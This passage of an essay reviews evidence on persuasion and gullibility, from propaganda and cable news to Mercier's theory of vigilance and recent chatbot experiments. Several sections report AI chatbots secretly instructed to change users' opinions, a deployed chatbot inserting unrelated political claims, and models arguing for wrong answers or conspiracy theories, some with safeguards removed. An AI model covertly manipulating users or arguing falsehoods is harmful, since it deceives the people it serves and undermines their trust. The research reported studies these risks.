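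Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) compared political messages chosen to suit each person with the single message that worked best for everyone. Targeting gave an advantage of 70 per cent or more for messages about an immigration bill, but no clear advantage for messages about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Using several facts about a person worked no better than using one. In an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) with 8,587 people, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. In Hackenburg's later experiments, personal details added less than a point to the chatbots' persuasive effect. Targeting may improve a message, but none of these studies found the powerful, hidden means of influence that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

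### A chatbot with hidden instructions

A newer fear is that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change users' opinions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A subtler version might go unnoticed for months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test the effect of secret instructions to persuade. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different groups. For the next eight weeks, some used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could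 come up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income at the end.

| | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, mainly because the chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. The researchers chose a subject that touches on jobs, money and AI, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered it.

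Lack of opportunity does not fully explain the gap between the covert and open conversations. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did encounter the chatbot's covert arguments moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but moved no further. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words of argument on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

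Part of the gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. In an earlier test, the same participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.10. So a hidden instruction can work if people are certain to discuss the subject. The effect of the open conversation would probably have faded too.

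A determined company could also try harder to persuade people than these researchers did, for instance by training a model to do it, but users would notice that more easily. Even the researchers' restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the covert chatbot was the manipulator in this experiment, and it did far worse than the one that argued openly. The comparison is not quite fair because the covert chatbot presented much less argument, but it presented less because it was hiding its attempt to persuade.

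### Radio, schools and cable news

The best evidence for large effects comes from studies of broadcasters and schools, which can reach people every day for years. Researchers have looked for accidents that exposed some places to more propaganda than others, because nobody has assigned whole populations to it at random.

Radio reception is one such accident. It depends on hills and the distance to a transmitter, which have little to do with a town's politics once researchers allow for things like its size. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used reception to study Germany. Before 1933, radio news favoured the elected governments, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good access to radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took control of the stations. By the election five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis. It later helped the party recruit members and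 encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

This is a much larger role for propaganda than the studies of Hitler's speeches found, but its effect still depended on the audience. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and made people less antisemitic where that history was weak.

Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found an effect that lasted half a century. They used surveys of Germans' attitudes to Jews from 1996 and 2006. Among people who had grown up under the Nazis, the share with extreme antisemitic views was two to three times as high as in the whole population. They had met the same message in school, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in films, and it was dangerous for adults to contradict it. Again the effect was largest where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. The surveys cannot separate the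 influence of schools from that of everything else in those years. Extreme antisemites were a minority even in this generation, but no advertising campaign has had an effect nearly as large and long-lasting.

Father Charles Coughlin is a better test of the master persuader, because he had no state behind him. He was a Catholic priest in Michigan whose radio sermons drew as many as 30 million Americans in the 1930s. He supported Roosevelt at first and then turned against him. Tianyi Wang (2021) compared counties by how well they could receive the broadcasts. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936 was roughly 2 points lower, a big effect by the standards of modern campaigns. The effect was larger in counties with many Catholics. But Coughlin had also told his listeners to vote for a congressman named William Lemke, and millions of them did not,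 since Lemke won about 2 per cent of the national vote while Roosevelt won 61.

Fox News, a conservative television channel, started in 1996 and reached some American towns years before others, depending on when local cable companies chose to carry it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared more than 9,000 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that didn't.

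People watch a cable channel more when its channel number is low. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used this to estimate that watching Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points. They also used a model to estimate that, without Fox News, the Republican share in 2008 would have been about 6 points lower. This second estimate is much less certain, because it extends the effect of a few extra minutes to the removal of the whole channel and assumes that viewers and politicians would not have adapted. Even a third of that effect would be far larger than any campaign achieves with advertisements.

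All these audiences heard one side for months or years. Voters who get a campaign's letter also get the other party's letters, but a daily programme can repeat its message before the effect fades, and nobody was allowed to contradict what German schoolchildren were taught. In most of these cases, the message also worked best on people who already leaned that way. German antisemitism was older than the Nazis, Coughlin did best among his fellow Catholics, and Fox viewers chose to watch.

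News sources may influence people as much by what they leave out as by what they say. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid a random selection of regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel, for up to seven hours a week. By the end of the month, these viewers had learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their opinions about the pandemic and about Trump had moved. So even loyal viewers responded to new information. Most of the change disappeared within two months, after the payments stopped and they mostly went back to their old viewing habits.

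Premise 4 is strongest in this form. Someone who controls what people hear for years can greatly change many of their views without any special talent. Such control is rare in a country with competing news media, though people can come close to imposing it on themselves.

### Close elections

Small effects can still decide close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News had moved about 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of the national vote by then. The same share of Florida's vote would be around 10,000 votes. In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, and he would have lost the election without those states.

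But if an election is that close, anything that moves a few thousand votes decides it. In 2000, a confusing ballot paper in one Florida county probably lost Al Gore, Bush's opponent, more than 2,000 votes, though it wasn't designed to persuade anyone. A campaign that can add 0.16 per cent to its vote, as in the Senate example, can win races that were already almost tied. But it can't choose which races those are, and the gain is too small to elect a candidate who is 5 points behind.

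## Why people are harder to fool than the view supposes

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that campaigns and propaganda usually achieve little because people check what others tell them. He calls these checks open vigilance. People take in far more from one another than any other ape does, but they reject much of what would harm them. *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) sets out this account, building on an article about "epistemic vigilance" that Mercier wrote with Dan Sperber and others a decade earlier. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he accepts that people make mistakes and denies only that they are strongly gullible, meaning that they accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others.

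### Why listening has to pay

Mercier starts from an argument he credits to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. He explained it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

1. Communication needs a sender and a receiver, and natural selection acts on both.
2. If sending messages did not benefit senders on average, they would evolve to stop sending them.
3. If listening did receivers more harm than good on average, they would evolve to stop listening, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight.
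4. Human beings have relied on what others tell them for most of their recent evolution.
5. So they must have been able to reject enough harmful messages to make listening worthwhile.

Even enemies can communicate under these conditions. A gazelle that sees a pack of wild dogs may jump up and down, which only a fit animal can do. The dogs learn that they probably wouldn't catch it, and both sides avoid a chase. A mother and her unborn child, by contrast, have mostly the same interests, but the child gains from taking more food than the mother would choose to give. It has no honest way to show how much it needs, so each side produces huge amounts of hormones to counter the other, and the child gets no more than it would have anyway.

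The argument is sound, but "on average" allows a lot of deception. Suppose a listener hears 95 useful messages, each worth one unit to her, and five lies that each do her ten units of harm. If she believes all of them, she still gains 45 units, so selection will not make her stop listening. The argument limits how gullible people can be, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as shrewd as Mercier thinks. To show that, he needs evidence of how people treat what they hear.

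### Four checks

Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe. In a typical experiment, people guess a quantity such as the length of the Nile, see the guess of someone equally well informed, and can then revise their own. Splitting the difference would be best, but on average people move only about a third of the way. They lose little accuracy by being this cautious. If the two guesses are equally good and their errors are independent, moving a third of the way cuts the typical error by 25 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for splitting the difference. A misleading guess also throws their answer off by a third less than if they had moved halfway.

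A good argument can overcome this resistance. Mercier and his colleagues gave people short puzzles that most of them got wrong with great confidence. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. People who hear this explanation usually accept it. Critics reply that people don't mind being wrong about a puzzle like this. Mercier's favourite answer is that Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert gave up the project of their lives when Kurt Gödel proved that it could not succeed. But they were mathematicians responding to a proof, and political arguments are hardly ever proofs.

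People also judge whether a speaker is competent, and do so from a young age. In a 2004 experiment by Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris, children aged three and four watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. When the adults then gave different names to an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed which adult was accurate tended to believe that adult.

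The last check is on the speaker's interests. Candice Mills and Frank Keil (2005) told children stories in which a character made a claim that either suited or went against his own interests, such as saying that he had won a close race. Children of seven or eight trusted the self-serving claims less, but those of five or six did not. If this check evolved, it still takes several years, and probably some experience of other people, to develop. Trusting others may provide that experience, since it lets people find out who is reliable. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling whom to trust.

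Levy's defence of trusting cues relies on the same two standards, competence and goodwill. These experiments show that people make such checks, but not how well the checks work against an expert deceiver, because nobody was trying hard to deceive the participants.

### Believing while distracted

Writing in Reason, Mercier compares how people treat what they are told to how omnivores treat food. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves and needs few precautions, while rats and humans try many foods and have to be more careful about each. If openness and vigilance evolved together in this way, a distracted person should become more stubborn. Many people assume instead that humans started out credulous and evolved defences as liars grew cleverer, which would make anyone tired or distracted easy to fool.

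The best-known evidence against him comes from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990). It tested the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that disbelieving it takes further effort. Thirty-five students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly taught them Hopi words but used nonsense words. After most statements, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button quickly. At the end, the students said which statements had been true. The table gives the percentage they got right.

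| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55 | 58 |
| False statements | 55 | 35 |

As Spinoza's idea predicts, interruption made the students forget that false statements were false but did not make them forget that true ones were true. However, each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35 per cent figure is based on 70 answers.

A later experiment found a similar effect on a more serious decision. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, had people read crime reports containing details labelled as false and recommend a prison sentence. According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who also had to watch for a particular digit recommended an average of about 11 years when the false details made the crime look worse and about 6 when they excused it, compared with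 7 and 6 years for people who could concentrate.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that the Hopi statements were a special case, because someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still doesn't know what it is. They repeated the experiment with 20 students and statements about people. Interruption again hurt memory for statements that are uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but not for statements that are informative when false, such as "this person owns a television", since someone without a television is unusual. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements. People showed no bias towards "true" for the implausible ones, which they seemed to treat as false from the start.

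The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, still defend automatic belief. They point out that animals had beliefs long before anyone could talk, and that those beliefs came mostly from sight and hearing, which are seldom wrong. It would therefore make sense for the mind to accept information by default and to gain the ability to reject it later. They also cite a finding that fact-checks work better when shown after a false headline than alongside it. The timing should not matter to a reader who is always vigilant, but one who accepts first and rejects with effort would be more likely to keep believing the headline when both arrive together.

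Porot and Mandelbaum agree with Mercier that people can spot implausible claims and dubious sources, but disagree with him about how often people do so. The later experiments make it unlikely that people begin by believing everything they understand. Gilbert's results probably do hold for claims about which the listener has no view, such as a stranger's conduct during a robbery. Liars can exploit this, but less than the manipulation view requires, because voters usually have some view of the politicians they hear about.

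### Lines and electric shocks

*Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022), Darwinian Business' review of the book, traces much of the modern belief in gullibility to experiments that psychologists ran after the Second World War. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked groups of students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about a third of the time, though people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

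Mercier takes this as evidence that people dislike standing out. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, conformity fell by about two-thirds, so most of them had not changed their minds about the lines. Some who gave in told Asch they had come to think the group was right, but that is a reasonable suspicion when several people with good eyesight all disagree with you. Still, this kind of conformity may be enough for a manipulator who only needs people who disagree to keep quiet.

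In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, participants were told to give another volunteer electric shocks for wrong answers, but the shocks were fake. About 60 per cent of participants went to the highest voltage, although the victim seemed to be in agony. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that this figure is probably too high, because those who suspected a trick were the most likely to continue. About a quarter of those who had no doubts went to the highest voltage. The experimenter also had to argue with participants, telling them that the research mattered and that he took responsibility. They tended to refuse when he simply gave orders.

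The lower figure depends on what participants said afterwards, and people who had just given a stranger what looked like dangerous shocks had good reason to say they hadn't been fooled. The true share is therefore probably between a quarter and 60 per cent. But the participants were trusting a scientist at a famous university to know what was safe, and he did know, since nobody got hurt. Their trust was based on a cue that is usually reliable, and a stranger in the street could not have counted on the same trust.

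### True and false headlines

Researchers have measured credulity more directly by asking people to rate real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They distinguish two things that people easily confuse, and illustrate the difference with two imaginary studies.

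| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| True news that people call accurate | 50% | 80% |
| False news that people call accurate | 20% | 50% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points |
| Errors on true news minus errors on false news | +30 points | −30 points |

Participants in the two studies are equally good at telling true from false, but those in Study A doubt too much and those in Study B believe too much.

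Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a very large gap for this field. They rated true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, and about 80 per cent of people did so in the studies with individual answers. Their errors leaned slightly towards doubt, by 0.32 standard deviations, and about 59 per cent of individuals doubted true news more than they believed false news.

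Whether news suited people's politics affected how much they doubted it, but made no clear difference to how well they told true from false. They were too sceptical of news that suited the other side, by about 0.58 standard deviations. The estimate for news that suited their own side suggests they were too credulous by 0.20 standard deviations, though this could be due to chance.

Excess doubt may do more harm than it seems, because most of the news people see is true. A reader who saw 95 true stories and 5 false ones would reject about 47 true stories and accept one false story if she judged them like the people in Study A. If she judged them like the people in Study B, she would reject 19 true stories and accept two or three false ones.

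These results have two weaknesses. Asking people whether a headline is accurate makes them think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling through a feed. The more serious weakness is the choice of false headlines. Fact-checkers pick stories they can show to be false, and many of those are easy to spot. Three of the papers instead used headlines collected automatically from news outlets and judged soon after publication. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. A skilled propagandist would write stories more like those headlines than like the crude ones fact-checkers collect, so the meta-analysis is strong evidence against general gullibility but weaker evidence that people can resist a careful liar.

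### Beliefs that cost their holders little

If people check what they are told so well, the existence of flat-earthers needs explaining. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently without acting on them. A man whose wife says she is at home tonight acts as if he had seen her there. Someone who says that the CIA carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 usually shows no fear that the CIA will silence him, whereas an employee who has seen her boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet out of fear.

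The Pizzagate rumour, which spread during the 2016 American election, was that senior Democrats ran a paedophile ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. Most people who said they believed it did nothing more than leave the restaurant one-star reviews, which suggests they did not take it literally. But one man went there with a gun. If a rumour reaches millions, a tiny share of people who take it literally can do great damage, even if Mercier is right about the rest.

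Professing an absurd belief can also bring rewards. People who feel they lack the status they deserve may enjoy thinking they know something scientists have missed, and they find friends who agree. An outrageous statement can prove loyalty to a small group because it makes the speaker unwelcome everywhere else. Mercier borrows the term "flattery inflation" from the political scientist Xavier Marquez to explain why North Koreans credited their leader with teleportation. A dictator hears ordinary praise from everybody, so it doesn't prove loyalty, and courtiers compete by saying things that make them look ridiculous. These explanations are plausible, but Mercier calls the loyalty and flattery accounts hypothetical.

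Quack medicine does affect what people do, but Mercier argues that bad treatments spread because they feel right, and that persuasive doctors have little to do with it. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, because people everywhere want to get the bad thing out of a sick body. Most of these cultures had never heard of Galen, the Roman Empire's most influential physician, whom historians often blame for bloodletting in Europe. The theories came later, when rival doctors needed to justify what their patients already wanted. Some people have also opposed vaccination wherever doctors have introduced it, but their stated reasons vary from place to place. They have claimed that vaccines cause autism or infertility, and opponents of the smallpox vaccine said it would turn people into cows. This is good evidence that the fear comes before the stories. Mercier admits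 that he has no good explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France.

Mercier treats violent rumours the same way. Mobs that attack a minority often cite an atrocity, but he thinks people who already want to attack look for an excuse. Porot and Mandelbaum offer a harder case for him from Burkina Faso. During the coup of September 2022, a rumour spread that the deposed president had taken refuge in the French embassy, and protesters tried to attack it. Many of them surely disliked France already, but even if the rumour created no hatred, whoever started it influenced where and when they acted.

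Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Mercier whether it was a bait-and-switch to excuse false beliefs because people do not act on them. Mercier accepted part of the criticism, saying that people are less vigilant about beliefs that don't matter to them at all. This concession is important because most political questions matter as little to a single voter as the distant exam did to the students who relied on cues. Mercier replied that voters usually judge the state of the economy quite accurately and know where candidates stand on the few issues they care about most. So persuaders can most easily sway voters on the issues they care about least.

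### Persuaders who have to bend

In *The Myth of the Closed Mind* (2012), the philosopher Ray Scott Percival asks the reader to imagine being a Marx or the leader of a sect, who wants to spread a doctrine widely without changing it. Percival argues that this is impossible, because a leader who ignores criticism loses believers, and one who answers it has to revise the doctrine bit by bit, though the name, flags and slogans may stay the same.

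Percival's test case is Jim Jones, some 900 of whose followers died in a mass suicide in Guyana in 1978. Jones had kept them away from outsiders, and Percival thinks he did so because he knew the doctrine would not survive much contact with critics. Isolation protected the doctrine but stopped it from spreading, and such groups rarely grow beyond about a thousand members.

This is a good argument against premise 4 where people are free to leave and to hear critics, but a much weaker one where the government controls the schools and the radio. The trade-off is also more painful for some than for others. A theorist who cares about his doctrine loses something each time he revises it, while a politician who only wants office can drop an unpopular promise and lose nothing he values. Such a politician may win a large following, but his followers have chosen much of the direction, as Socrates pointed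 out to Callicles.

### Scams

Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never report it. Mercier himself was once conned out of twenty euros by a well-dressed man who claimed to be a hospital doctor who needed a cab and didn't have his wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes Mercier comparing the man to Samuel Thompson, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850 and was the first person to be called a con man. Thompson greeted strangers as old acquaintances, complained that people no longer trusted each other, and asked them to prove him wrong by lending him their watches. Mercier thinks Thompson's victims may not have entirely trusted him but were too embarrassed to say so.

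The reviewer replies that this makes deception look common, since every society has rules of politeness and some people will always exploit them. The reply is fair. Politeness does leave people vulnerable, because someone can suspect a lie and still hand over the watch to avoid being rude.

A scam can be profitable with very few victims, however. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a fortune so often say they are from Nigeria, when that trick is so well known. He argued that sending emails costs almost nothing but corresponding with the people who reply takes time. An absurd story puts off anyone who would see through it later and leaves only the most promising victims. If a fraudster writes to ten million people and one in 100,000 sends him $2,000, he makes $200,000. A politician who persuaded the same share of ten million voters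 would gain 100 votes. Scams show that some people are very gullible, or that many people are occasionally gullible, but the manipulation view is about most people.

Wiblin pressed Mercier on schemes that catch more people, such as day trading. Studies suggest that at least 90 per cent of day traders, who buy and sell shares within hours or days, lose money. Mercier answered that nobody has to persuade them to do it, since they are drawn to trading as others are to gambling. This answer is mostly convincing, but a company that designs gambling machines still exploits a weakness, even if it persuades nobody.

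Mercier's answer on multilevel marketing is weaker and does not overcome the objection. These companies recruit people to sell products such as food supplements and to recruit others, and only the few who join early can expect to make money. He suggested that many sellers enjoy the companionship and lose little, but said he did not know the data. Most recruits hear about the scheme from friends, who believe in it, so checking whether the speaker means well does not expose the problem. The mathematics of growth is also hard to do in one's head, and the false belief costs its holder money.

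### Village checks in a world of mass media

Defenders of the manipulation view can also say that the checks evolved in small groups of people who knew one another, and that strangers now use research and technology to get past them. Mercier accepts this mismatch and compares it to diet. Cheap food surrounds us, he says, yet even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent. But eating a tenth too much every day for years can make someone obese, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intends. Small errors in judging news could add up in the same way, as they did for the reader with a 9-point bias.

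Mercier's better reply is that unfamiliarity mostly makes people more suspicious. A viewer who sees an advertisement knows that the company wants her money, cannot question it and hears no real argument, so she falls back on what she already thinks. That fits the small effects of campaigns. The same suspicion leads people to reject true messages from scientists and journalists they have never met, which Mercier considers a more common mistake than accepting false ones. He points out that nearly all the people who believe the 2020 election was stolen have heard the correct version and rejected it. But they also accepted the false version from politicians they trusted, so undue doubt explains only part of what happened.

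Most of the evidence also comes from rich countries. Only 2 per cent of the participants in the headline studies were in Africa. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a survey in four countries of the Sahel, south of the Sahara, where WhatsApp users were more hostile to France than non-users, and frequent users were the most hostile. False stories about the French army circulate widely there, so the messages may have caused the hostility. But people who already disliked France may have used WhatsApp more. The survey is therefore a reason to run experiments there, not a refutation of Mercier.

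The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict makes a different complaint about scale, that our ancestors never met competing strangers on television, so the failure of an advertising campaign is weak evidence of how humans evolved to deceive and resist deception. This is correct and weakens the link between Mercier's evolutionary story and his historical evidence. But it does not help the manipulation view, which is about modern electorates, so what matters is whether campaigns fail, whatever the evolutionary reason.

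People often fail to notice that several sources are repeating one original. Mercier himself points out this weakness, which is the one mass media exploit most easily. Suppose a woman gives a rumour a 10 per cent chance of being true, and thinks each friend is three times as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it from one friend should raise her estimate to 25 per cent. Hearing it from five friends who found out independently should raise it to about 96. If all five read the same post, her estimate should stay much nearer 25, though slightly higher because they all found the post believable. In a village she could ask each of them how they knew. Online she may see only that thousands of accounts agree, and one person may be running all of them.

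## Do true arguments have an advantage over false ones?

People who respond to reasons can still come to believe something false. A woman who believes a rumour because thousands of accounts repeat it is responding to evidence, but she may be wrong. Liars can also invent reasons that are more convincing than any the facts provide.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander argued that truth has an advantage. He was replying to writers such as Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, who thought facts and logic had failed against Trump and recommended gripping stories or emotional appeals instead.

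Alexander calls a method of winning symmetric if it works equally well for whoever uses it, and asymmetric if it works better for those who are right. Violence is symmetric, and so are documentaries. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. His argument runs like this:

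1. Rhetoric, films and force serve a false cause about as well as a true one.
2. So a side that relies on them wins only by luck.
3. In good conditions, the side that is right can offer stronger evidence and better arguments.
4. People who listen in those conditions do a little better than chance at recognising this.
5. So argument favours the truth slightly, and a slight advantage adds up.

Suppose the side that is right wins 55 conversations in 100. Being right hardly matters in a single conversation, but after 101 independent conversations that side has about an 84 per cent chance of having won most of them, and after 1,001 it almost certainly will have. If the method of persuasion works equally well for true and false claims and both sides are equally skilled, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many conversations they have.

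Alexander also explains why the side that is wrong would agree to take part. He imagines a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. They both agree to take the medicine, because each expects it to cure the other.

The premise about luck assumes that both sides have equal resources. Tobacco companies can usually afford more films than health charities, so symmetric weapons favour the richer side. This strengthens Alexander's case for argument. His claim that logic, done right, can prove only true things is weaker. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and listeners often have to take the premises on trust.

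He sets five conditions for a real debate. Two people with opposing views talk to each other, instead of one publishing articles at the other. Both have chosen to be there and hope to get something out of it. They respect each other and accept that they may be wrong. No audience is cheering for a quick put-down. They agree on the question and stick to it.

Alexander thinks hardly anyone has tried this. When he searched online for accounts of debating Trump supporters, he found many pages calling it pointless, but the debates they described were things like a shouting match at a rally. His own essay against Trump produced no sudden conversions, though several Trump supporters wrote that it had shifted some of their views. This is weak evidence, since people who finish a political blog post and comment politely are unusually open to argument. His conditions also make the claim hard to refute,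 because whenever a debate fails, he can say that someone was not looking for the truth. A fair test of the claim needs questions with known answers.

### Groups solving puzzles

True arguments do very well on logic puzzles, which have known answers. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 98 Swiss students a puzzle about whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Alone, 22 per cent solved it. After discussion in groups of three to five, 63 per cent did. All 11 groups with a member who had already solved the puzzle adopted the solution, and in five of them one person convinced others who all agreed on the wrong answer. The researchers left out a group that rejected the solution because a widower, for instance, might count as neither married nor unmarried.

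The students who were right also tended to be more confident, which might have persuaded the others. But in four of the 11 groups somebody else was the most confident. Another experiment used written arguments, with no speaker. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent changed their minds after reading one short argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle gave up their answer after reading an argument against it. Trouche and colleagues then altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only one person in 26 was persuaded by it.

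Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that in large groups, too, a surprising correct answer spreads when people can argue, but spreads little or not at all when they can only show each other their answers. Most people, even specialists, expect discussion to help less than it does, according to Mercier, Trouche and colleagues in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*.

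The advantage shrinks when the reasoning is harder to follow. On one arithmetic problem that Trouche and colleagues gave to French ten-year-olds, the right answer won in only 8 of the 13 groups where a child had found it, and confident children often prevailed. In an older experiment, schoolchildren gave more wrong answers after discussing a physics problem that depended on a concept they had not learned. The puzzle experiments also didn't include skilled liars. People argued for the wrong answer because they had made the obvious mistake, which anyone who had solved the puzzle had probably already considered and rejected.

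In politics, a group member can seldom prove an answer to the others, and studies of citizens deliberating give less consistent results. Discussion sometimes brings opinions closer together and sometimes makes them more extreme. In 2008 the political theorist Dennis Thompson judged the findings mixed or inconclusive. Mercier thinks this is partly because people are better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own. If he is right, discussion helps most when people disagree, while a group that agrees from the start mostly collects more reasons for what it already thinks.

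### The same chatbot on both sides

With AI, researchers can have the same skilled persuader argue for both true and false claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions, each with two options. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

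| | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70 |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78 |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55 |

Claude's dishonest arguments lowered people's accuracy slightly more than its honest ones raised it. But 70 people in 100 would have been right without a persuader, so Claude had far more people to mislead than to correct. Its honest arguments corrected about 41 per cent of the people who would otherwise have been wrong, while its dishonest ones misled about 22 per cent of those who would have been right. That looks like a large advantage for the truth, but some of it must arise because people who don't know an answer are easier to persuade than people who do.

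Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, largely removed that difference by choosing 30 questions, 15 of them about physics, that students got right only about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then argued for one of the two answers, and students were not allowed to look anything up. In the first experiment, it persuaded 76 per cent of students when it argued for the truth and 82 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, a gap that could be due to chance. True arguments had an advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer.

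Costello's earlier chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs by arguing against them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, on a scale from 0 to 100.

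| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the top two rows, neither side had a clear advantage. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative. But large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. When the chatbot without safeguards argued against the theory, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

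The bottom row is the best evidence for Alexander's view. When the chatbot kept to accurate claims, it lost little or none of its power to argue against conspiracies, but about two-thirds of its power to promote them. Part of the loss came from conversations in which it looked for accurate support, found little and argued against the theory instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it persuaded less. So the advantage came from the speaker being honest rather than from listeners spotting false claims.

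However, the chatbot could still raise belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, like the firm that reports only its favourable drug trial. Costello and colleagues also tested four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Three promoted conspiracy theories effectively. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

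True arguments did better when people were asked what they would post publicly. In the same four-model experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 points. After it argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could be chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they half believe, although the experiment measured only intentions and nobody actually posted.

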